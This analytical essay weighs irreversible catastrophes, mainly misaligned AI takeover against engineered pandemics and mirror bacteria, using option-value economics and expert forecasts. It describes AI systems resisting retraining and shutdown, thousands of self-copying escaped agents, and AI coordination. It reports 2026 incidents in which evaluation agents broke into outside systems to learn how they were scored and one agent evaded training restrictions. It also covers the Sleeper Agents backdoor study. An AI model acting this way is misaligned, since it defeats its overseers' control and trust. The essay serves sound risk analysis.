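The lack of feedback also makes research harder. In the Chen study described earlier, teams of AI agents improved quickly because a benchmark scored every attempt. Research on a risk that nobody can safely observe has no such score, and a researcher might work for months on a method that would fail when it mattered. Irreversibility makes prevention more urgent, but it can also make each hour of research less productive.

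### The price of closing off a choice

Economists have studied the third argument most closely, and it applies to small losses as well as catastrophic ones. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) developed the idea that an irreversible decision has an easily overlooked drawback, because it removes the chance to decide later with better information.

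The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The income from crops is fairly predictable, but nobody knows what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. The government can still clear the forest later if it preserves it now, but it can't undo the clearing. An ordinary cost-benefit study would compare clearing the forest now with keeping it forever, and would leave out the option of waiting to learn more before deciding. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of clearing now and keeping the forest forever, is called the quasi-option value.

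A simpler example shows why waiting has value. Suppose an action yields 10 immediately and later either gains 40 or loses 60, with equal chances. Doing nothing yields 0. A decision maker who waits gives up the first 10 but learns which result is coming before having to choose.

| Choice | If the result is good | If the result is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to undo it | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 0 |
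| Wait, learn, then choose | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Act now and undo it after learning, if necessary | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 | 30 |

The irreversible action is worth no more than doing nothing, so the quasi-option value of waiting is 20. If people can undo the action, acting at once is best, because they collect the first 10 and still avoid the loss of 60. The rows have the same possible gains and losses and differ only in whether the decision maker can still respond to the news.

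An irreversible action has to meet a higher standard, but a large enough benefit can still justify it. If the immediate payment were 40 instead of 10, the irreversible action would be worth 30 and would beat waiting. The value of waiting also depends on how reliable the news is. If the news is right only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 10 rather than 20, and at 60% or below, waiting is worth nothing. The OECD likewise says that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the ignorance.

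The information also has to arrive whether or not people act. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed this, an assumption they called "independent learning". If people learn only by acting, waiting teaches them nothing in the example, and they would do better to try the action on a small scale. Acting at a tenth of the size is worth 0 on average, but it shows whether the rest is worth doing. Going ahead with the other nine tenths only after good news is worth 18, nearly as much as learning for free. This works only if a small trial is possible and its result also holds at full scale.

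How much this matters in practice is unclear, because few people have measured it. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to learn more first lowered the average amount they would pay by over 75%.

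### When the prospect of learning favors less caution

These examples treat the decision as all or nothing, and caution is harder to justify when the decision is how much to do. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decision makers who face the same uncertainty now but expect to learn different amounts before their next choice. If the choice is a single irreversible step, expecting to learn more always makes people less willing to take it. Similarly, a planner who can turn farmland into highways but can't turn it back will pave less land the more they expect to learn.

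Epstein found no such general rule for saving. Spending money is irreversible in the sense that it limits what a person can do later, so someone who expects better information about investments might save more to use it. But better information also makes their future more comfortable, so they might spend more now. In Epstein's model the outcome depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how much a person dislikes gambling with a given share of their wealth. A person whose relative risk aversion is exactly 1 is indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve their wealth. The prospect of learning makes people save less if their relative risk aversion is above 1, and more if it is below 1.

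Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar condition for goods whose use may cause damage later, such as a potentially toxic substance. Expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence" (how strongly uncertainty makes them save) is more than twice their aversion to risk. With the preferences Epstein used, this again requires relative risk aversion below 1, and economists often assume a higher value. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that irreversibility favors caution in more cases than economists had generally recognized, though not when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

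Both of Epstein's results bear on AI. Releasing a system that might take power and never give it back is close to an all-or-nothing step, so the prospect of learning more is a reason to wait. Deciding how much compute to use for safety this year is more like deciding how much to save. Expecting much better safety tools next year could be a reason for a company to do more safety work now, so that it can make the most of them, or to do less, and option value alone doesn't settle which.

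### Irreversible losses on both sides

Losses caused by being careful can also be called irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. If someone plays tennis all afternoon instead of working, that afternoon is gone. If a government delays an oil project by five years, it can never supply the oil when it otherwise would have. Sunstein therefore suggests looking at what people mean when they call only some losses irreversible. Sometimes they mean that it is worth giving something up to keep options open, and sometimes that nothing could replace what they would lose, as with an extinct species. The second meaning explains why people might refuse to trade self-government for wealth, but as Sunstein says of environmental harms, it does not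 point to any particular policy.

In an earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein warned that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of a problem. Climate policy is the standard case. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, and the warming caused by waiting may be impossible to reverse. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims notes that the sunk cost of acting often has the larger effect, which favors less protection. He reconsiders this for cases where damage becomes irreversible past a tipping point.

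The choice OpenAI described has the same structure. Giving up superintelligence forever would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition if it kept humanity from ever reaching technological maturity. People can end a delay, although deaths in the meantime from diseases that advanced AI might have cured would be permanent. Option value therefore gives a much stronger reason to postpone superintelligence than to give it up forever.

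Research labor raises the problem on a smaller scale. A company can move its agents from one risk to another within a day, but it can't get back the hours they have already worked. Suppose it spends all the time before AI becomes dangerous studying takeover, and an engineered pandemic turns out to be more urgent. The lost research time matters as much as the harm it could have prevented. If that harm was also permanent, the company's focus on takeover was an irreversible mistake.

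The option-value argument favors finding out where research would help before committing all the labor. Suppose a company has 100 agent-weeks before its next model. Each week of takeover research prevents 3 units of harm if the available methods work and none if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Each week of work on pandemic defenses reliably prevents 1 unit. Putting all 100 weeks into takeover research prevents 150 units on average, and putting them all into pandemic defenses prevents 100. If the company instead uses 10 weeks to find out whether the takeover methods work, then puts the other 90 wherever they do more good, it prevents 180 on average. The result would be the same if the two risks were swapped.

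## The argument for putting misaligned takeover first

Permanent losses deserve extra weight, but that alone doesn't favor work on takeover over work on any other danger that might be permanent. The case for takeover also needs the claim that AI systems which had seized power would act to keep it. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A successful misaligned takeover is permanent, because the AI systems in power would resist correction.
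2. Misuse and structural disruption usually leave people able to recover.
3. Scarce research labor should go first to preventing harms that people can't recover from.
4. Research before a takeover can make one less likely.

The second premise is the easiest to attack, because an engineered pandemic, a human power grab or a slow loss of human influence might be as permanent as a misaligned takeover. The Windows on Theory blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists concentration of power among a few humans as a possible AI catastrophe, alongside misuse and loss of control. Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, argue that gradual changes in the economy, culture and politics could cause an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

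How much the third premise demands is also unclear. Taken strictly, it would assign every agent to preventing a takeover with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, even while a likely pandemic threatened millions. Few people would accept that. A milder version gives permanent losses extra weight but not absolute priority, so the argument depends on how likely a takeover is and how likely it is to last.

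### Why AI systems would hold on to power

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), lead the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *The Problem* gives the reasoning behind the first premise. To finish a long and complicated project, a system has to keep working toward its goal despite obstacles. The chess program Stockfish does this within chess. It keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, and switches plans when one is blocked. MIRI expects the same persistence from superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity.

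A system this persistent would also resist correction. If people gave it a different goal, it would stop pursuing its current one, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It has the same reason to prevent a shutdown, which would also end its work on the goal. It only needs a goal and enough foresight to see what would obstruct it, and doesn't need to fear death. It also has a reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence with different goals.

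A misaligned AI that took over would try to stop people from retraining it, switching it off or building a rival, which are also the main ways people could recover. Ordinary disasters involve no such deliberate opposition. Australia's rabbits evolved resistance to the myxoma virus, but they couldn't identify the people who released it and try to stop them.

Human dictators fight back, but many still fall because they grow old and depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to obey. An AI system doesn't age, and copies of it could take over the office jobs. But software alone can't mine ore or repair power lines. Until machines can do nearly all physical work, AI rulers would need people, who could go on strike. MIRI expects this dependence to end soon after superintelligence arrives. As a minimum, it asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten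 thousand times faster than humans, or about 200 years of thought a week. MIRI acknowledges that physical experiments would slow them down, but nobody knows by how much. If building enough robots took decades, people would have that long to resist.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives an example of an error that destroys the means of repair. NASA could not send a mechanic to its Viking 1 lander on Mars, but it could send new software by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to help the lander's aging battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. In a takeover, people would lose the ability to make corrections in much the same way, except that the AI would be trying to take that ability away.

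### When a takeover might not last

The first premise is about *successful* takeovers, and an attempt could fall well short of success. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, divide loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and can be contained only with difficulty and perhaps heavy losses. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The researchers placed 12 scenarios from the literature on a graph of severity against persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt.

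The graph is less informative than it looks, because Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for both measures. An expensive but brief event would look more persistent than it was. They also left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain, although a world in which people survive without power is the hardest case for the first premise.

A takeover might also involve many systems acting separately. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) defines a decisive strategic advantage as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AI systems could have it:

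- One system could succeed alone.
- Several systems could succeed by coordinating.
- Several systems could succeed without coordinating if they all sought power within a short time.
- Several systems could succeed without coordinating even if their attempts were spread over a long time.

People have the best chance of correcting takeover attempts that happen far apart in time. If one agent escapes and starts copying itself in one country, and another does the same elsewhere six months later, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins.

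Whether they can depends on how fast the copies multiply and how fast people remove them. Suppose 100 unauthorized copies of a system are running, and their number would double every month if nobody intervened. If people remove 60% of the copies each month, the number shrinks by a fifth every month, and after two years fewer than one is left on average. If they remove 50%, the number stays constant. If they remove only 40%, it grows by a fifth every month and reaches about 8,000 in two years. A partial takeover could therefore become irreversible without any dramatic event, because the copies got a little better at hiding.

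Other AI systems might stop one that rebels. Carlsmith thinks people may need their help, because humans could not supervise a superintelligence or defend against it unaided. But then the AI systems together would hold more power than the people relying on them. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to negotiate a division of the spoils that does nothing to protect humans. Carlsmith is more hopeful about preventing this by denying them private channels, although he doubts it would work against highly superintelligent systems. Even if other AI systems resisted a takeover, people could die in a war between AI systems that neither side wins.

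MIRI doesn't expect a victorious AI to leave people alive. It compares humans to the horses that people stopped keeping for work once they had cars. If a few million people did survive, they might live comfortably, but the loss would still be permanent unless they escaped or the AI let them go. Escape would probably get harder with time, because the AI would keep improving its technology while the people had only what it allowed them. Such a takeover would be less final than extinction, but probably not by much.

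The AI rulers' goals could also change. MIRI argues that an AI would protect its goals from change, but also that nobody knows how to reliably give a superintelligence a chosen goal. An AI that built a smarter successor might face the same problem, and the successor might end up with different goals. This makes AI rule less stable than the first premise suggests, but it does little to restore human control. MIRI thinks most possible goals would be bad for people, so a random change would probably replace one set of indifferent rulers with another. It would help only if people were still alive and the new goals happened to include their freedom.

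In an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith considered a world in which misaligned systems had sought power and caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. He gave a 40% chance that this would grow into permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and a 95% chance that such disempowerment, if it happened, would be an existential catastrophe. These are one philosopher's guesses, but he is right about where the uncertainty lies. The first premise is probably true of a takeover that removes people's power everywhere, and much less certain of anything smaller.

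### How likely experts think it is

Surveys ask different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results, including answers to several versions of the question about extinction, each given to different respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants between June and October 2022. About half were specialists and the others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them.

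MIRI also quotes figures given by Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, and Jan Leike, who was leading OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence at the time.

| Who | When | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts survey) | October 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers (same survey, other wording) | October 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% (median) |
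| AI specialists in the forecasting tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 | About 5%, later raised to over 10% |
| Leike | August 2023 | Superintelligence causes an extinction-level catastrophe | 10% to 90% |
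| Hinton | April 2024 | AI poses an "existential threat" | Over 50% |
| MIRI's research leadership | Undated | Extinction, if governments don't respond aggressively | Over 90% |

The AI Impacts results are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the researchers who got the narrower question gave a median probability twice as high. Many of them had probably not thought much about the number before being asked. Hinton's figures vary too. He has also said that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years.

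Neither survey asked the question that the first premise raises. Forecasts of extinction leave out takeovers that leave survivors, and a single overall probability doesn't separate the chance that AI systems try to seize power from the chance that they succeed. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed as one of three questions the book leaves open. Both surveys also took place before AI agents were doing much research and before any had broken into another company's systems.

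Even the superforecasters' low estimate of 0.38% implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives, counting only people alive today. That is ample reason to work on the problem, but not enough by itself to put it first.

### The break-ins of 2026

Substantial evidence from real incidents first appeared in 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face from July 11 to 13 while taking part in an evaluation of hacking skills. METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

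Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not establish until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organizations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. On September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, an agent in a training run got around restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and paused most other work in which its most capable models could use tools.

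In all these cases people found the misbehavior and could still undo it, or at least stop it. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much people can learn about large failures from small ones.

The hopeful view is that failures will grow gradually and give people many chances to learn. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher points out that companies are giving each generation of AI longer and more responsible tasks. The researcher thinks a takeover without warning is very unlikely, because misaligned systems would have to hide their intentions perfectly for years while still making mistakes at everything else. If things did go wrong, people would have "had many shots and missed them all". The July and September incidents fit this account rather well, in that people had chances to learn from them and missed them.

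Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the last step is different in kind. Their book separates the time before AI can kill everyone or resist changes to its goals from the time after, when it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Researchers can run tests only in the first period, and a system that reasons well will know which period it is in. They compare this to judging whether a co-worker would make a good dictator by giving him pretend powers over a town. He knows that the townspeople can beat him up, so his good behavior is weak evidence of how he would act with a real army. In his essay, Yudkowsky adds that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion.

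Carlsmith's view lies between these. He grants that people can't learn from an existential catastrophe, but notes that this is true of any such risk, however unlikely. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water also gets only one try at finding out whether it contains deadly poison. For him, the level of concern depends on how likely the failure is and whether people can practice in similar enough conditions, as they could before the moon landing, which succeeded for that reason. In a passage that a reader quotes in reply to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn about it beforehand from experiments and failures.

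The 2026 incidents support Carlsmith and Christiano on one point, because OpenAI did learn something it could not have learned from theory. About 700 agents had joined an unauthorized attack, so coordination between AI systems is now a practical problem. But the incidents are weak evidence about the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. If METR is right about the motive, the agents were trying to understand their test better, and they made little effort to wait for a safer moment. Fixing that behavior shows that developers can deal with reckless systems, but not that they can deal with a patient one, which would behave well until it could win.

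There is also a selection problem, because "every known incident was contained" would be true even if some agents had gone unnoticed. The best reply is that models should deceive clumsily before they can deceive skillfully. MIRI cites "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept the secret during evaluations and reasoned about when to lie, but MIRI describes that reasoning as incompetent. If abilities grow gradually and someone is looking closely, developers should catch the clumsy models before skilled ones exist. This advantage shrinks if detection takes months, as it may have at Anthropic, and new models also arrive every few months.

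### Whether research beforehand can help

MIRI is one of the strongest defenders of the first premise, but it would reject the fourth if the research labor came from AI. It thinks plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI are unsound, and that the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence until scientists agree that doing so is safe. So it would want governments to ban superintelligence, which would mostly take diplomats and lawyers, and would not want AI agents assigned to takeover research.

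But some research can make a takeover less likely without solving alignment. Carlsmith suggests ensuring that no single system ever becomes strong enough to defeat everyone else, partly by improving defensive technology. He also thinks researchers have neglected how AI systems coordinate, and that preventing coordination could be an important defense while the systems are only somewhat smarter than people. Stix and colleagues focus on the conditions around a system, because researchers don't understand well enough which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They ask developers to consider where they use a system, which resources it can reach and what it is allowed to do, and to give it only the permissions its task requires.

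AI agents can probably do more of this work than of the deeper kind, because people can check whether a restriction blocks an action. The September incident shows that testing restrictions is not trivial, but a failed restriction is easier to recognize than a model that is only pretending to share its developer's goals.

These measures would have to keep working indefinitely. Stix and colleagues expect that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misaligned goals or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue, in *Against racing to AGI*, that the risk comes more than once. The first AI that matches the best humans at everything might be safe and a later, more powerful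 one might not. If each of 50 generations of AI has a 1% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. Research that halves the risk for every generation would lower the total to about 22%, while research that removes the risk for only the first generation would leave it at about 39%.

So the fourth premise is strongest for research whose results carry over to later systems, and "takeover first" can't mean doing the work once and moving on. Alignment would also remove only one of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. They accept that aligned AI might help with the other four, which include misuse and a war to stop a rival from getting powerful AI first.

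Their strongest objection is that much of safety research consists of finding out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if nobody can then stop its development or release. Competition makes stopping harder and leaves less time for research. If companies develop AI twice as fast, they have only half as long to study safety with each generation before the next replaces it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they could hold back for weeks or months, but neither has yet had to do so for years while a competitor moved ahead.

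## Engineered pandemics: could misuse be just as final

The case for prioritizing AI takeover assumes that people can usually recover from misuse. An engineered pandemic is the hardest test of that assumption, because a disease keeps spreading after the person who released it loses control of it or dies. AI might help someone start a pandemic even if no AI system sought power.

How far people could recover from a pandemic depends on how bad it was. It could kill a great many people but leave enough farmers, doctors and officials to carry on, as Covid-19 did. It could make civilization collapse, with food, water, power and government failing almost everywhere for months or years. Or it could kill everyone. Mass death that leaves society working has a finality close to zero unless something worse follows, and nobody knows the finality of a collapse.

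### What forecasters expect

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 10 for misaligned AI. These are one philosopher's judgments. Each estimate combines extinction with unrecoverable collapse, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from each.

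The Forecasting Research Institute separated these outcomes in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports the median forecasts for pathogens up to 2100. The table adds the tournament's figures for AI. Its last column divides the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast, which gives a rough idea of how final each group thought such a catastrophe would be.

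| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

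By the experts' estimates, an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be at least as likely to end in extinction as an AI catastrophe of the same size. By the superforecasters' estimates, it would be about 14 times less likely. The biorisk experts and the superforecasters disagreed mainly about whether anyone would survive such a pandemic. Their estimates of the chance that one will happen differed by less than a factor of four, but their estimates of the chance that an engineered pandemic will cause extinction differed by a factor of 100.

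Dividing one median by the other is crude, because the result is not the ratio that a typical forecaster would give. It also leaves out permanent losses that leave survivors, an omission that probably matters more for AI.

The experts' 33% is especially fragile. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the organizers had recruited some of the tournament's experts for their interest in existential risk. The organizers feared that a written debate would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked these questions in a separate survey, where nobody had to defend an answer. Over the tournament, the superforecasters cut their estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens about tenfold, while the experts raised theirs slightly. The superforecasters, however, earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

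The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, yet they gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimate to specific ways extinction could happen. They may also have been considering a scenario the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. If so, part of their 1% is takeover risk that was counted as pandemic risk.

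Other estimates that Williams collects run from 0.01% to Ord's 3.3%, although they define the outcome in different ways.

### Why it is hard for a disease to kill everyone

Infectious disease contributed to fewer than 4% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Few of the extinct species were as numerous or widespread as humans.

People also isolate themselves to avoid infection. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its ports to keep out the influenza pandemic, and nobody there died of it. Neighboring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. A deadlier disease would frighten more governments into closing their ports, and communities that were already remote would need to do little to stay isolated.

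Vaccines and drugs take months to develop, but masks, air filters and sealed rooms work against an unidentified pathogen. RAND's report *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense* considers how the United States would cope with three catastrophic pandemics if it had to rely on such measures.

In 2025 another RAND team studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one. Nuclear war did not meet this standard, because people are too dispersed and there are too few warheads to ruin all the farmland. The team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, even though a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000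 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to repopulate the Earth. It concluded that several pathogens together could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off.

Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to do to cause human extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, get people to help while hiding its plan, and keep operating without human support. The last is necessary because the AI would still have to reach the survivors after society collapsed.

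A human attacker could hardly keep hunting for survivors. Anyone who released the pathogens would lose electricity, transport and helpers along with everyone else, and would probably die too. Only an AI that no longer needed people could do so. This makes the argument for putting takeover first stronger than it looks, because disease would most reliably cause extinction as part of an AI takeover. Misuse by people could still cause extinction if a pathogen reached isolated communities without anyone's help.

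### Mirror bacteria

A disease that spreads only between people dies out when the survivors are few and far apart. An organism that could also live in soil, water and other animals would not die out this way, and survivors might be exposed to it again whenever they went outside.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of such an organism in *Science*. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes the dangers of bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Many of these molecules have a handedness, like a glove, and living things use only one version of each. Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and microbes that prey on them. Mirror bacteria might therefore escape both immune systems and predators.

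The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They thought that even a mirror bacterium that infected fewer species could do "unprecedented and irreversible harm". New antibiotics or resistant crops would protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy such countermeasures in every ecosystem or keep up as the bacteria evolved.

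The warning is more credible because some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most were skeptical of the danger at first. But it is all inference, since nobody has observed a mirror organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that the bacteria would start at a disadvantage because they could use fewer nutrients. kz24.news' Russian-language *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports a caveat from British scientific advisers that mirror molecules might help a bacterium escape immunity but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells. And an infection that killed a substantial fraction of species would not necessarily kill every human, because some people might live behind filters and grow food indoors, though nobody knows how many or for how long.

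Mirror life is also at least a decade away, according to the *Science* article. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, a RAND paper by Glickstein and four colleagues (2026), gives a range of 10 to 30 years. AI could shorten that, and The Straits Times lists it among the things bringing mirror life closer. Still, there is time to prevent it, and prevention doesn't depend much on research. Adamala and colleagues recommend that funders refuse to support attempts to create mirror bacteria and that regulators control some of the necessary components, while scientists continue to study individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs. The expected benefits of the bacteria themselves are small, so few people would have to give anything up, whereas many would if advanced AI were not built.

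### Whether survivors could rebuild

Few people study what would happen after a global collapse. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that no university has a department for it and that governments have little reason to plan for a world in which their countries may not exist. *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of past collapses, includes a chapter by Haydn Belfield on collapse, recovery and existential risk.

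In the most detailed public analysis, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation of a catastrophe. She judged extinction "exceedingly unlikely" if 50% of people were killed, "very unlikely" if 90% were killed, even with ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter, and "fairly unlikely" if 99.99% were killed.

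Part of her reasoning is that the food, fuel and tools left in shops and warehouses would keep some survivors alive for a year to a decade, during which they could learn to farm. Between 1 and 2 billion people already live by subsistence farming. She estimates that a population of only 100 to 1,000 with enough of both sexes could recover, and that the probability of extinction exceeds 50% only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left.

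Scattered groups would also fail separately. Suppose 8 million survivors form 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which Rodriguez acknowledges is not quite true.

That assumption is reasonable for droughts and failed harvests, which are local, but not for a contagious disease. If there were a 5% chance that the pathogen would persist and eventually reach every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were. Groups could reduce that danger by avoiding one another, but isolated groups might be too small to sustain themselves. Rodriguez names this as one of her main uncertainties. Her conclusion is therefore more convincing for a pandemic that burns out quickly than for one that remains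 in animals or the environment.

Historical evidence on whether societies recover from mass death is mixed. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. Kingdoms, churches and universities survived, though the population took well over a century to recover. After Europeans reached the Americas, the diseases they brought killed roughly 90% of the indigenous population. Indigenous peoples survived, but the Aztec and Inca empires did not, and outsiders took most of the land. In both cases, there were still societies elsewhere that could trade with the survivors, share knowledge with them or conquer them. Survivors of a global pandemic would have no such outside societies to help or threaten them.

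Survivors of a collapse might avoid extinction and still never recover. Rodriguez set aside the possibility that they would stagnate for centuries, suffer another catastrophe or end up in a lasting dystopia, any of which could make the loss permanent. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people would manage it again, but industry arose in one place and spread from there, so history gives little evidence of how often it would arise. Survivors would have books, scrap metal and domesticated crops, which their ancestors lacked, but previous generations have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach. These points don't justify a specific probability, but they are good reasons not to treat the chance that a collapse would be permanent as zero.

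### Losses that come after the disease

A pandemic that left billions alive and the power on could still lead to a permanent loss through what people did next.

One way a pandemic could become irreversible is by starting a nuclear war. Years after Covid-19 appeared, governments still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. If a far deadlier disease appeared, a government that believed a rival had released it might retaliate before anyone could establish the truth. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer's team thought that firing all of them would probably still leave survivors, but they would be hungry and cold, and the disease might still be spreading.

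Another is emergency rule. Leaders who take exceptional powers to fight a disease may refuse to give them back, and AI could help them keep those powers.

The pandemic could also disrupt safety work on AI. Governments would want AI systems to search for treatments immediately, and might let companies skip tests or give agents direct control of laboratories. Illness would leave fewer people to review the agents' work, and human review is already a bottleneck. A company that had delayed a dangerous model might release it because lives were at stake. But the pandemic could also give safety researchers more time by closing chip factories and slowing AI development. Nobody has estimated which effect would be larger.

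These aftereffects could matter more than the disease itself. Suppose a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity has a 1% chance of causing extinction directly and raises the chance of a later permanent loss, through war, dictatorship or takeover, from 10% to 15%. Its finality is then about 6%, and five sixths of that comes from the aftereffects. The 15% is invented, but the example shows why an estimate of extinction alone can miss most of the danger.

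The possibility that a pandemic causes later losses also makes the priorities less clear. Preventing the pandemic would prevent those losses, but so would making AI that stays safe in a crisis, at least for those that involve AI. Some takeover research therefore also protects against the worst effects of pandemics, and some pandemic research protects against takeover.

### How much AI helps an attacker

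The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

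Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. Those with AI did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before they stopped. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

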